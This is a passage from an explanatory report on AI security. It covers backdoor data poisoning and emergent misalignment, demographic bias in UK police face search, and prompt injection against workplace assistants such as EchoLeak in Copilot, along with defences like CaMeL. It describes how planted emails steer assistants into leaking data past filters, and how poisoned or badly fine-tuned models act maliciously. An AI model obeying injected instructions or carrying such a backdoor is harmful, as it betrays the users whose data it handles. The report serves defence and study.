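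This confirms that pretraining poison can outlast later training, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for such an attack. In this experiment, 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a rarer trigger, and the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the earlier study did, so a harmful action seems to need far more poison than gibberish does. The team trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so they couldn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the dataset grows.

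The evidence on model size is also mixed. Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026) reports the opposite for a milder attack, in which planted public comments made models favour one name over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning can correct a general preference but rarely includes a secret trigger.

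### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Flawed data can also change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the data, without a trigger or an attacker. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with deliberately insecure answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment.

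According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the context in which the model gave the code mattered. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that affected models contain patterns of activity that resemble a character, including a "toxic persona". They propose that training on bad answers strengthens such a character, which then affects other answers too.

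Betley's team chose the bad code on purpose, but a company could cause the same problem by carelessly buying a poor dataset. The risk seems to depend on the form of the data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause the problem, but fine-tuning them on machine-written questions and answers based on the same documents did. A company that fine-tunes on synthetic answers therefore has more reason to worry than one that adds ordinary web pages.

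Reported rates of misalignment vary widely. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, describes models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless preferences. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 150 times, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. After training on odd aesthetic tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned. After training on scatological preferences, the rate was 4.52%. The critique compares these results with a rate of 4.01% that another study found after training on explicitly misaligned code, so malicious data may not be necessary to cause misalignment.

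The training method may matter more than the content. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites experiments by Drake and Eberstadt in which the misalignment rate was 4.75% after low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, and 21.4% after full fine-tuning of a model with 32 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rate also depends on the judge and its thresholds, and that damage to a model's general abilities can look like misalignment. None of these figures can be taken as the rate for insecure code in general.

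Wang and colleagues restored normal behaviour with only a few hundred benign examples. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies, such as mixing in benign data, can hide the misbehaviour until a cue in the prompt brings it back. The accidental defect then works much like a backdoor with a trigger that nobody chose.

### Measures against poisoning and against mistakes

A hypothetical software company fine-tunes a coding assistant on 100,000 questions and answers. A saboteur working for one of its contractors adds 90 examples in which the name of a certain project triggers a hidden flaw in the code. Separately, an honest employee copies 5,000 answers from an outdated manual, all of which contain insecure database queries.

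The table applies the five kinds of measure in the draft European standard to both problems. The particular measures are examples.

| Kind | Measure | Place | Does it also catch the honest mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Vet suppliers and record where each example came from | Governance and infrastructure | Partly: the record shows which answers came from the old manual, but someone must know it is outdated |
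| Prevent | Limit who can change the dataset and check that files are unaltered | Infrastructure | No: the employee has permission, and the answers were wrong on arrival |
| Prevent | Filter the examples before training | In the model | Yes, if the filter looks for insecure code as well as signs of an attack |
| Detect | Test the model's behaviour with many kinds of prompt | Governance | Yes, and more easily than the backdoor |
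| Detect | Scan the assistant's answers for security flaws during use | Around the model | Yes |
| Respond | Roll back to an earlier version | In the model | Yes, if that version predates the mistake |
| Respond | Suspend the contractor's access | Infrastructure | No: the contractor didn't cause it |
| Resolve | Remove the bad examples and retrain | In the model | Yes |
| Control | Require a person's approval before the assistant's code runs | Around the model | Yes, if the reviewer recognises the flaw |

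Measures that depend on identity or permission do little about mistakes. For example, a checksum can show that nobody has altered a file since it arrived, but the employee's 5,000 answers would pass that check. Measures that examine the data's content or limit its effects usually work against both poisoning and accidental errors.

Filters find widespread faults more easily than rare ones. If the company inspected 200 examples at random, it would expect to find ten of the insecure answers, but would have only about a one-in-six chance of finding any of the saboteur's. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method for predicting emergent misalignment from the training data. A language model then flags an example for removal if it predicts that many like it would make a model worse. This test works better for the outdated manual than for the saboteur's 90 examples, which look harmless individually.

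Cleaning data is worthwhile even if it misses some bad examples. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of flawed fine-tuning data made models more dishonest, but that the effect weakened as the data got cleaner. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter must catch nearly all poisoned documents to prevent backdoors, partly because the ones they made read like ordinary technical text. Even so, if an attacker needs 250 documents to get through, a filter that stops 99% of them would force the attacker to publish about 25,000, which is much more work and more likely to attract attention.

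Rollback won't remove a backdoor that came from the pretraining data of a model the company bought, because every version the company has made contains it. Retraining on the company's own clean examples might remove a simple backdoor, as in the GPT-3.5 Turbo test, or leave a harmful one in place, as in the experiment on agents. The company may have to replace the model.

Retraining can also introduce new faults. AI News reports that ETSI's baseline standard treats a model retrained on new data as a new version, which requires fresh security tests. Under the standard, operators should also check their logs for gradual changes in behaviour and keep an audit trail to help investigate suspected poisoning. Both measures would also help with the outdated manual.

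Because clean data is hard to guarantee, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command to act, and the software around it can block that command, run it in an isolated environment or ask a person for approval. These checks reduce the damage even if no one finds the poisoned data. They do little for a loan model that wrongly rejects an applicant, since the rejection looks like any other.

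Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must commit to their documents before defenders inspect the data and the trained model. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting any documents into a dataset, rather than inserting enough of them. Both points are fair, but only a developer who keeps and searches the training data has this advantage. A company that buys a finished model usually has no pretraining data to search.

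### Why a poisoned model can pass an accuracy test

An accuracy test gives the average result over a set of questions. Let p be the share of test questions that contain the trigger, N the model's accuracy on normal questions and T its accuracy on triggered ones. The test score is then

(1 − p) × N + p × T.

If no question contains the trigger, p is zero and T does not affect the score. In that case, the company could test its assistant on 5,000 questions, get a score of 90% and learn nothing about the backdoor. Even if five questions named the saboteur's project and the assistant failed all five, the score would fall only to 89.91%.

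In two experiments, poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoored Pythia model on eight standard benchmarks, and its scores differed from the clean model's by at most one percentage point. In the agent study, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

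The same test can miss an honest mistake for other reasons. Insecure code often runs correctly, so a test that only checks whether programs give the right output would pass the 5,000 bad answers. And if the company takes its test questions from the outdated manual, the "correct" answers will contain the same flaws as the model's. A separate security test with answers from another source would catch the manual's flaws. Testers would also have to guess or search for the trigger to find the backdoor. CEN and CENELEC's draft has separate clauses on testing resistance to poisoning and on adversarial testing.

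### Poisoning as data manipulation

Bezombes and colleagues consider poisoning a form of data manipulation. Quality standards refer only to "data manipulation", so developers may not realise that the measures in them also apply to poisoning. The ENISA study suggests guidance that makes this connection, and it identifies ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, as particularly useful for protecting data against poisoning.

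CEN and CENELEC make the connection in a note to their definition of data poisoning, but they oddly take the term "data manipulation" from ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring the size of software. There it means any processing of data other than moving it, including adding two numbers. The note therefore gives developers the familiar term but doesn't help them recognise an attack.

Treating poisoning as data manipulation has the advantage of discouraging a company from running separate checks for problems that look alike in the data. Bezombes and colleagues want traceability procedures that cover missing groups of people, deliberate poisoning, and wrong labels, such as a dog labelled as a wolf, whether accidental or deliberate.

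They also explain where existing standards fall short. An ISO 9001 certificate applies to an organisation, so a company could hold one and still have a bad dataset. Some models are too opaque for ordinary quality checks. Data may come from many sources and change several times before training, and existing standards did not fully cover the history of data and AI components. Systems that keep learning during use are even harder to check, because new data is very difficult to check in real time. In 2023, the continuous checks these systems would need still required research.

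The word "manipulation" suggests that somebody has altered data that used to be correct, but an attacker can plant a backdoor by publishing his own web pages, without altering any existing data. An integrity check would find nothing wrong, because the developer's copy matches the original pages. Retrieved documents, which the draft standard's definition of poisoning also covers, can likewise contain text that misleads a model without anyone having tampered with it.

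The other difficulty is that quality control often tolerates a low rate of defects. This is reasonable for accidental errors, which tend to do less harm when they make up a smaller share of the data. But if the software company accepts one faulty example in 1,000, a dataset of 100,000 can contain 100 faulty examples, which is more than the 90 the saboteur needed.

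## Face recognition with unequal error rates

A system's errors can fall mostly on one group of people even when its average error rate looks tolerable. In December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published a test of the face search on the Police National Database, which police forces across the UK share. The search wrongly suggested matches far more often for Black and Asian people than for white people, a failure of fairness that involved no attacker.

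### How a false match arises

An officer starts with a picture of an unknown person. This picture, called the probe, may come from CCTV, a doorbell camera, a phone or social media. The software turns the face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the highest-scoring photographs form a list of candidates. Police run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. A trained operator and then an investigator must look at any match and seek other evidence before acting on it.

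The match threshold is the minimum score a photograph needs to get on the list. The system's owner sets it "to implement a policy", according to slides by Grother, a biometrics researcher at NIST. If the person in the probe has no photograph in the database, the correct result is an empty list, and any candidate is a false positive. The false positive identification rate is the share of such searches that return at least one candidate.

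A false match usually puts someone other than the person in the probe image at risk. For example, if a camera films a shoplifter whom police have never detained, the software may return a similar-looking woman whom police arrested six years ago, making her a possible suspect for a theft in a town she has never visited. Most false candidates share the probe's sex and ethnicity, so a high false match rate for probes of Black women mainly affects Black women in the database.

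### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, describes the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It examined version 5.5 of a product from the company Cognitec, the version the police use. It had photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, including custody-style portraits, phone pictures and selfies. For the database, it used about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

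The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had a photograph in the database. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them, so it looked nearly perfect for every group. The large differences in false matches appeared in another 3,914 searches, in which the volunteer had no photograph in the database.

The table converts the laboratory's rates into false matches per 10,000 searches of this second kind. A search that returns several wrong people counts as one false match.

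| Person in the probe | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 7,160 | 3,850 | 990 | 120 |
| Black men | 2,680 | 620 | 40 | 0 |
| Asian women | 4,800 | 2,090 | 300 | 0 |
| Asian men | 3,860 | 1,580 | 530 | 40 |
| White women | 1,490 | 320 | 10 | 0 |
| White men | 840 | 160 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.80, with the sexes combined, the figures are 550 for Black people, 400 for Asian people and 4 for white people. At 0.90 the laboratory found no false matches for anyone.

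News reports said that the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is unreliable because the figures for white volunteers are based on very few errors. The standard error of the overall white rate is as large as the rate itself, as one would expect if a single white volunteer had produced all the false matches. The rate for Black women is still clearly higher. Allowing for chance, the figure for Black women at 0.80 is probably between about 480 and 1,500.

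The reliability of a match also depends on how often the wanted person is in the database. Suppose police search for 10,000 Black women at a threshold of 0.80, and 1,000 of them have a custody photograph. The software would find 994 of the 1,000, but it would also return the wrong person in about 891 of the other 9,000 searches. Nearly half of the searches that produced a match would therefore identify an innocent woman. For white women, the same calculation gives 986 correct matches and about nine false ones.

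Real searches differ from the test in ways that could make false matches more or less likely. The national database is over 100 times larger, which gives each probe more chances to match a lookalike. It probably holds a smaller share of Black women, who account for about 1% of the arrests in the figures the laboratory used. But even 1% of its 19 million photographs would be 190,000, six times as many photographs of Black women as in the test. When the laboratory adjusted its results at 0.70 to match those arrests, Black women still made up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates, while White men, who were 69% of the arrests, made up 29%.

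### The police decision on the threshold

A higher threshold removes false matches but also rejects some correct ones. In the test, raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the false-match figure for Black women from 990 to 120. The success rate fell only slightly, from 99.0% to 97.4% of the people who were in the database. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the remaining false matches but lowered the success rate to 91.9%, and this loss was unequal too. The software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

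Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. According to the council's documents, the change had greatly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

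That drop is far larger than the test would suggest. One likely reason is image quality, because the volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, while a blurred CCTV image gets a lower score even when the match is correct. Another is that some of the lost matches were false. Out of 10,000 searches, 4,200 stopped producing a match, and anywhere from a few hundred to nearly all of those could have held useful leads. The forces' complaint was reasonable if most did, but they couldn't tell that from a count of matches. They needed to follow up a sample and see how many candidates were the right person.

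The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office said that at the operational setting, the algorithm finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. The laboratory's figures suggest this means a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are wide.

### Countermeasures for unequal error rates

At the model level, the remedy is a better algorithm or more representative training data. Such gaps often arise because the training data includes too few faces from a group, although the laboratory tested the finished software and did not look for the cause. The police can't retrain Cognitec's model, but they could have bought a newer one. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, version 5.5 dates from 2020 and the company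 has since reached version 5.9.

Newer face recognition software can still be unfair. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from the vendor blog CaraComp, cites research finding that the top-performing system of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Buyers therefore need results for each group as well as a ranking.

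The police have two controls outside the model, the match threshold and human review. The Home Office relies heavily on review, which the laboratory did not test. Suppose reviewers reject nine out of ten false matches for every group. At a threshold of 0.80, the figure for Black women falls from 990 to 99 and the figure for white women from 10 to 1, so the harm is much smaller but the ratio between the groups is the same. Review is also hard, because the software has picked out the people who look most like the person in the probe image.

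Other evidence is a better check than a second look at the face, if officers use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was detained for 11 hours over a US carjacking even though she was eight months pregnant and the suspect in the surveillance footage was not. The federation counts at least nine documented US wrongful arrests linked to face recognition. UK forces had reported none from the national database by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned after a false match.

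Governance measures include tests before purchase, equality assessments and outside oversight. The Home Office upgraded the search in 2021, found in 2022 that false positives were higher for women, and commissioned the laboratory's test only in the winter of 2023. A purchase contract could have set a limit, such as ten false matches per 10,000 searches for any group, measured at the threshold the police would use.

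Responsibility was also split. The minister Sarah Jones explained in *Police* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, that the Home Office provides the system, while the forces that use it must satisfy themselves that they meet the Public Sector Equality Duty. The duty requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups. But the Home Office had the first findings in March 2024, as Jones told Parliament in January 2026, and police chiefs did not hear of the bias until six months later, so forces could not assess the error rates in the meantime.

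Conventional cybersecurity would not change the error rates. Encryption protects the stored photographs, but the software has to decrypt them to compare faces, and it then produces the same scores. Access control determines who may search, but an authorised officer gets the same false candidates as an intruder would. Intrusion detection looks for unusual activity, so it would not flag a routine search by a trained officer. If stricter access halved the number of searches, it would also halve the number of false matches, but the rate per search would stay the same.

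The database still needs all three, since it holds pictures of millions of people, many of whom were never convicted. Deleting photographs on time helps with both problems, because a thief can't steal a deleted picture and the software can't match it to a stranger.

### Masks and manipulated photographs

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a camera something designed to fool face recognition, such as a realistic mask or a printed photograph. In a related attack, the attacker feeds the system an edited image. Both are forms of evasion, and the attacker may want to pass for someone else or to avoid being recognized.

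Suppose a burglar wears a silicone mask modelled on his neighbour. Police run a CCTV still through the database, and the top match is the neighbour, who has an old custody photograph. Someone with a grudge could get the same result by editing the neighbour's face into a doorbell clip and giving it to the police. The algorithm has worked correctly in both cases, because the picture does resemble the neighbour, and a more accurate algorithm might give him a higher score.

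The main defence is therefore to find out whether the picture shows a real face. Grother's slides put attack detection in a separate step from comparison and mention challenge and response, such as having a traveller at a border gate turn her head. A gate can also measure depth, which exposes a flat photograph. Police searching old footage can't use challenge and response, so they have to look for the edges of a mask or signs of editing, obtain the original file from the camera's owner, and check other cameras nearby.

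None of this helps the people at risk of ordinary false matches. The volunteers' pictures were genuine, so a perfect detector would have accepted every one, and the figure for Black women would still be 990. A poor detector could add a second disparity by mistaking real faces for masks more often in one group, and a gate would then keep turning those travellers away. Developers therefore need to measure the detector's errors by group too.

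| Measure | Place | Unequal false matches | Mask or edited photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithm or training data | In the model | Can narrow the gap | Little help against a good likeness |
| Higher threshold | Around the model | Fewer for every group, but more missed suspects | Stops poor likenesses, but makes it easier to hide behind a disguise |
| Trained review and other evidence | Around the model | Can clear the wrong person | Can clear the wrong person |
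| Detection of masks and editing | Around the model | No effect | The main defence |
| Encryption, access control and intrusion detection | Infrastructure | No effect on the rates | Protect stored photographs, not the camera's view |
| Tests before purchase, impact assessment and oversight | Governance | Reveal the gap if results are split by group | Reveal the weakness if testers try attacks |

Only the third measure serves much the same purpose in both columns, because an alibi protects the neighbour whether someone framed him or the system mistook him for someone who looks similar.

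### Criticism, inspection and new law

The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that the data protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before publication, despite regular contact with the Home Office. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

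The Home Office replied that it had already bought a new algorithm, and that the police had reissued their training and updated their equality assessments. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. According to CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, the inspectors reported in November 2026 that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches, that forces did not always record their searches, and that they kept custody photographs they should have deleted. These findings weaken the Home Office's case for relying on human review.

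The same month, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers promised a specific law, mandatory independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported that digital rights groups had written to the Home Office in June, setting out the minimum protections they thought such a law needed.

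Police forces can start using the new algorithm in 2027, a year later than the Home Office first expected. The ministry now describes it as "without bias". In 2025 it claimed only that police could use the algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old software also comes close to that 2025 description at a threshold of 0.85, where the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in false matches, although Black women had 120 per 10,000 and white women had none. The new algorithm's fairness will also depend on the threshold, and police have already lowered one threshold to get more leads.

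## Prompt injection against a workplace assistant

A workplace assistant is a language model that can search an employee's email and documents to answer her questions. Anyone who can email her can therefore get text into the model's input. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, leak confidential data. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Unlike the police face search, which went wrong without an attacker, EchoLeak could cause harm only if someone exploited it.

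### What an outsider's email could do

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker with no account at the victim's company and no way to question Copilot directly. He only had to email an employee instructions for the assistant. If she later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email to answer it, the instructions could make it pick out sensitive details from her other messages and files. Her own software would then send those details to the attacker's server as it displayed the answer, without her clicking on anything.

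Suppose a purchasing manager at a building firm keeps five suppliers' bids in her files. One supplier sends her a note about delivery times that also contains instructions for Copilot. The next day she asks Copilot to compare the bids, and the supplier receives his rivals' prices.

The attack broke the boundary between text from outside the company and information meant only for people inside it. Aim Security called this an "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model). Copilot had permission to read both the note and the bids, so putting them in the same prompt broke no access rule. The researchers found gaps in all three safeguards Microsoft had added: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that limited the addresses the page could contact.

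Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Security published its findings in June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of attackers "weaponizing" prompt injection to take data from a working product. "Weaponizing" is a strong word here, because researchers demonstrated the attack and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

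The flaw is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records two Common Vulnerability Scoring System scores for it, 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both described it as exploitable over a network without privileges or any help from the victim, so they probably disagreed about the consequences of an attack.

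### Instructions and data in one stream

When the manager asks her question, software assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, the question itself, and the emails and files that seem relevant. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, so they reduce the chance that the model will act on instructions in an email but don't eliminate it.

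Security specialists often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on programs that use the language SQL to query databases. Suppose a staff directory looks up employees by pasting whatever a visitor types into a SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can add another command, perhaps to copy the whole table. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the name separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a name to look up.

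In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can keep them separate, but a language model only predicts the next token, so engineers have no such distinction to enforce. If a job applicant hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's model to approve him, the line reaches the model in the same form as the recruiter's own request. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection.

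David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using privileges the outsider lacks. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and less harmful. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may have to do the job without a language model.

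He also worries about timing. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after companies had built thousands of websites without protection against it. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software in much the same way.

The argument shows that today's models have no guaranteed protection against prompt injection, but it doesn't show that attacks will often succeed. A model that predicts tokens can still learn to ignore instructions in emails almost every time, and developers can build the missing separation between instructions and data into the software around the model.

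### Training a model to rank instructions

AI developers try to train models to separate instructions from data, because the input format does not. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training its models to prioritize system messages, then developer messages, user messages, and tool output, in that order. A retrieved email counts as tool output, so the model should use it as information and ignore any command in it that conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction.

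OpenAI taught models this ranking with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards good responses. Each exercise contains an instruction from a higher-ranking source, such as to answer only "yes" or "no", and a message from a lower-ranking source meant to make the model break it. The instructions are easy to follow, so a failure usually means that the model obeyed the wrong source. A short program checks the answer because a model acting as judge could make mistakes. OpenAI also designed the exercises so that a model could not score well by refusing everything.

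After this training, a version of GPT-5 Mini followed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones in 91% of cases on one public test, up from 76%. Its score on a set of hard science questions stayed at 83%. Its user preference score fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.40, as did its win rate against an older model, from 71% to 66%.

Developers now publish attack results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against several models released in 2026. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

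| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no outer safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt, no outer safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without outer safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt | 7.03% without outer safeguards, 2.09% with them |
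| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 8.5% |

The first three rows and the Opus 4.8 results come from VentureBeat. The Opus 5 results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the GPT-5.6 Sol result from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the Astra figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The two results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, may cover different sets of attacks, so they don't show which model is safer.

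Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a narrow coding environment but often failed to resist attacks when operating a computer through its screen, so a buyer needs test results from the setting where the assistant will be used.

Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 attempts. The measured success rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, which suggests that the model consistently resists some attacks but is weak against others, which an attacker can reuse once they find them.

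Even a very low success rate can be enough for an attacker who sends a lot of email. An attacker who reached 1,000 assistants would expect about 38 successes at a rate of 3.77%, and about two at 0.21%. TechRepublic notes that these percentages are not the chance of a real breach. OpenAI uses a model it trained to attack other models, which most criminals don't have, but criminals can try settings that OpenAI never tested.

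### Filters and the design of CaMeL

A filter checks text before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. Filters are cheap, and a company can add one to a model it bought from someone else. But researchers have defeated many published filters by adapting their attacks to each one. An attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways, so David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases. He prefers marking outside text as data, which makes attacks harder, but warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it will "stop" prompt injection.

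CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, takes a different approach. They accept that outside text may fool a model and arrange the software so that a fooled model can do little. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classes CaMeL under the "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text.

Suppose the purchasing manager asks her assistant to find the new delivery date in a supplier's email and send it to the site foreman. With CaMeL, the work would go roughly like this:

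1. The planning model sees the manager's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, extract a date, look up the foreman's address, and send him the date.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email and labels its contents as coming from the supplier.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, receives the email and returns a date.
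4. The interpreter labels the date as derived from the supplier's email.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might allow a date from a supplier to go to an employee, but forbid sending anything to an address that came from the email itself.

If the supplier's email contains a hidden command to send him the other bids, the reading model may well be fooled, but it cannot open files or send messages. The program has no step that opens the bids, and nothing in the email can add one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL is more resilient to unfamiliar attacks because it checks where data came from instead of searching for suspicious phrases.

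The main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as handling email while attackers plant instructions in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences: limiting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text.

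An average loss of seven percentage points is modest for an office assistant, but CaMeL handles one kind of task badly. If the manager says "do whatever the supplier asks in his email", the planner can't write the program without reading the email. It must refuse, ask her for more detail, or let outside text influence the plan. Somebody also has to write the policies, and strict ones lead to frequent requests for approval, which the manager may learn to accept without reading.

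CaMeL also leaves some attacks possible. The supplier can still make the reading model return a false date, and the interpreter will send it on because the program requires a date. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that Python is hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a simpler language designed for security. The policy can also check only the actions its designers anticipated. EchoLeak sent data out while displaying an answer, and a designer might easily not count displaying an answer as an action.

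### Least privilege and limits on outgoing data

Copilot could read everything the employee could read, which for a manager might be 30,000 files. If the building firm applied least privilege by limiting the assistant to one project folder at a time, an injected instruction could reach perhaps 50 files. That would greatly reduce the damage from most attacks, but it would not protect the bids in the example, because the manager had asked Copilot to compare those files.

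David C recommends a stricter rule that came out of an online discussion between two developers. While a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading the supplier's note, the assistant could then open only what the supplier himself could open, and the bids would be safe. But the manager could no longer ask it to check the note against his rivals' bids, which is a reasonable request. Reddy and Gujral similarly propose a hard separation between outside emails and internal documents, and they too accept that the assistant will sometimes ignore relevant information.

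The firm can also control where data may go. An attacker gains nothing from making the assistant read a secret unless the secret gets out, so Reddy and Gujral recommend strict limits on the addresses that the assistant's page can contact. EchoLeak got around Copilot's list of approved addresses through an approved service, so a firm must check what each approved service can do as well as who owns it. Ordinary email gives attackers an even larger opening. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if a system may send email, an injected instruction can put the stolen data in a plausible message.

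The customer cannot control some of these limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from the provider's servers, so it might never appear in the user's browser logs or her employer's computer monitoring. Only the provider could reliably have seen or blocked the transfer.

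### Reports and patches

Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft privately and waited for the fix before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The fix took about four months. It reached every customer at once because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, whereas office computers can go months without an ordinary update. But customers have to trust Microsoft that the flaw is fixed.

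A patch closes only one route. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, in which a phishing email could make the assistant collect information from the inbox and hide it in a link that the user still had to click. A researcher found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Aim Security found EchoLeak six months later. OpenAI learned of ShadowLeak in June 2025 and fixed it in early August.

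Companies that use assistants need some governance of their own between patches. David C's advice follows the ETSI specification that later became EN 304 223. He wants developers to learn about prompt injection and the people who own the risk to accept that some of it will remain. He also recommends keeping detailed logs, possibly including the model's full input and output. Attackers usually need several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

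### What NIST's proof shows

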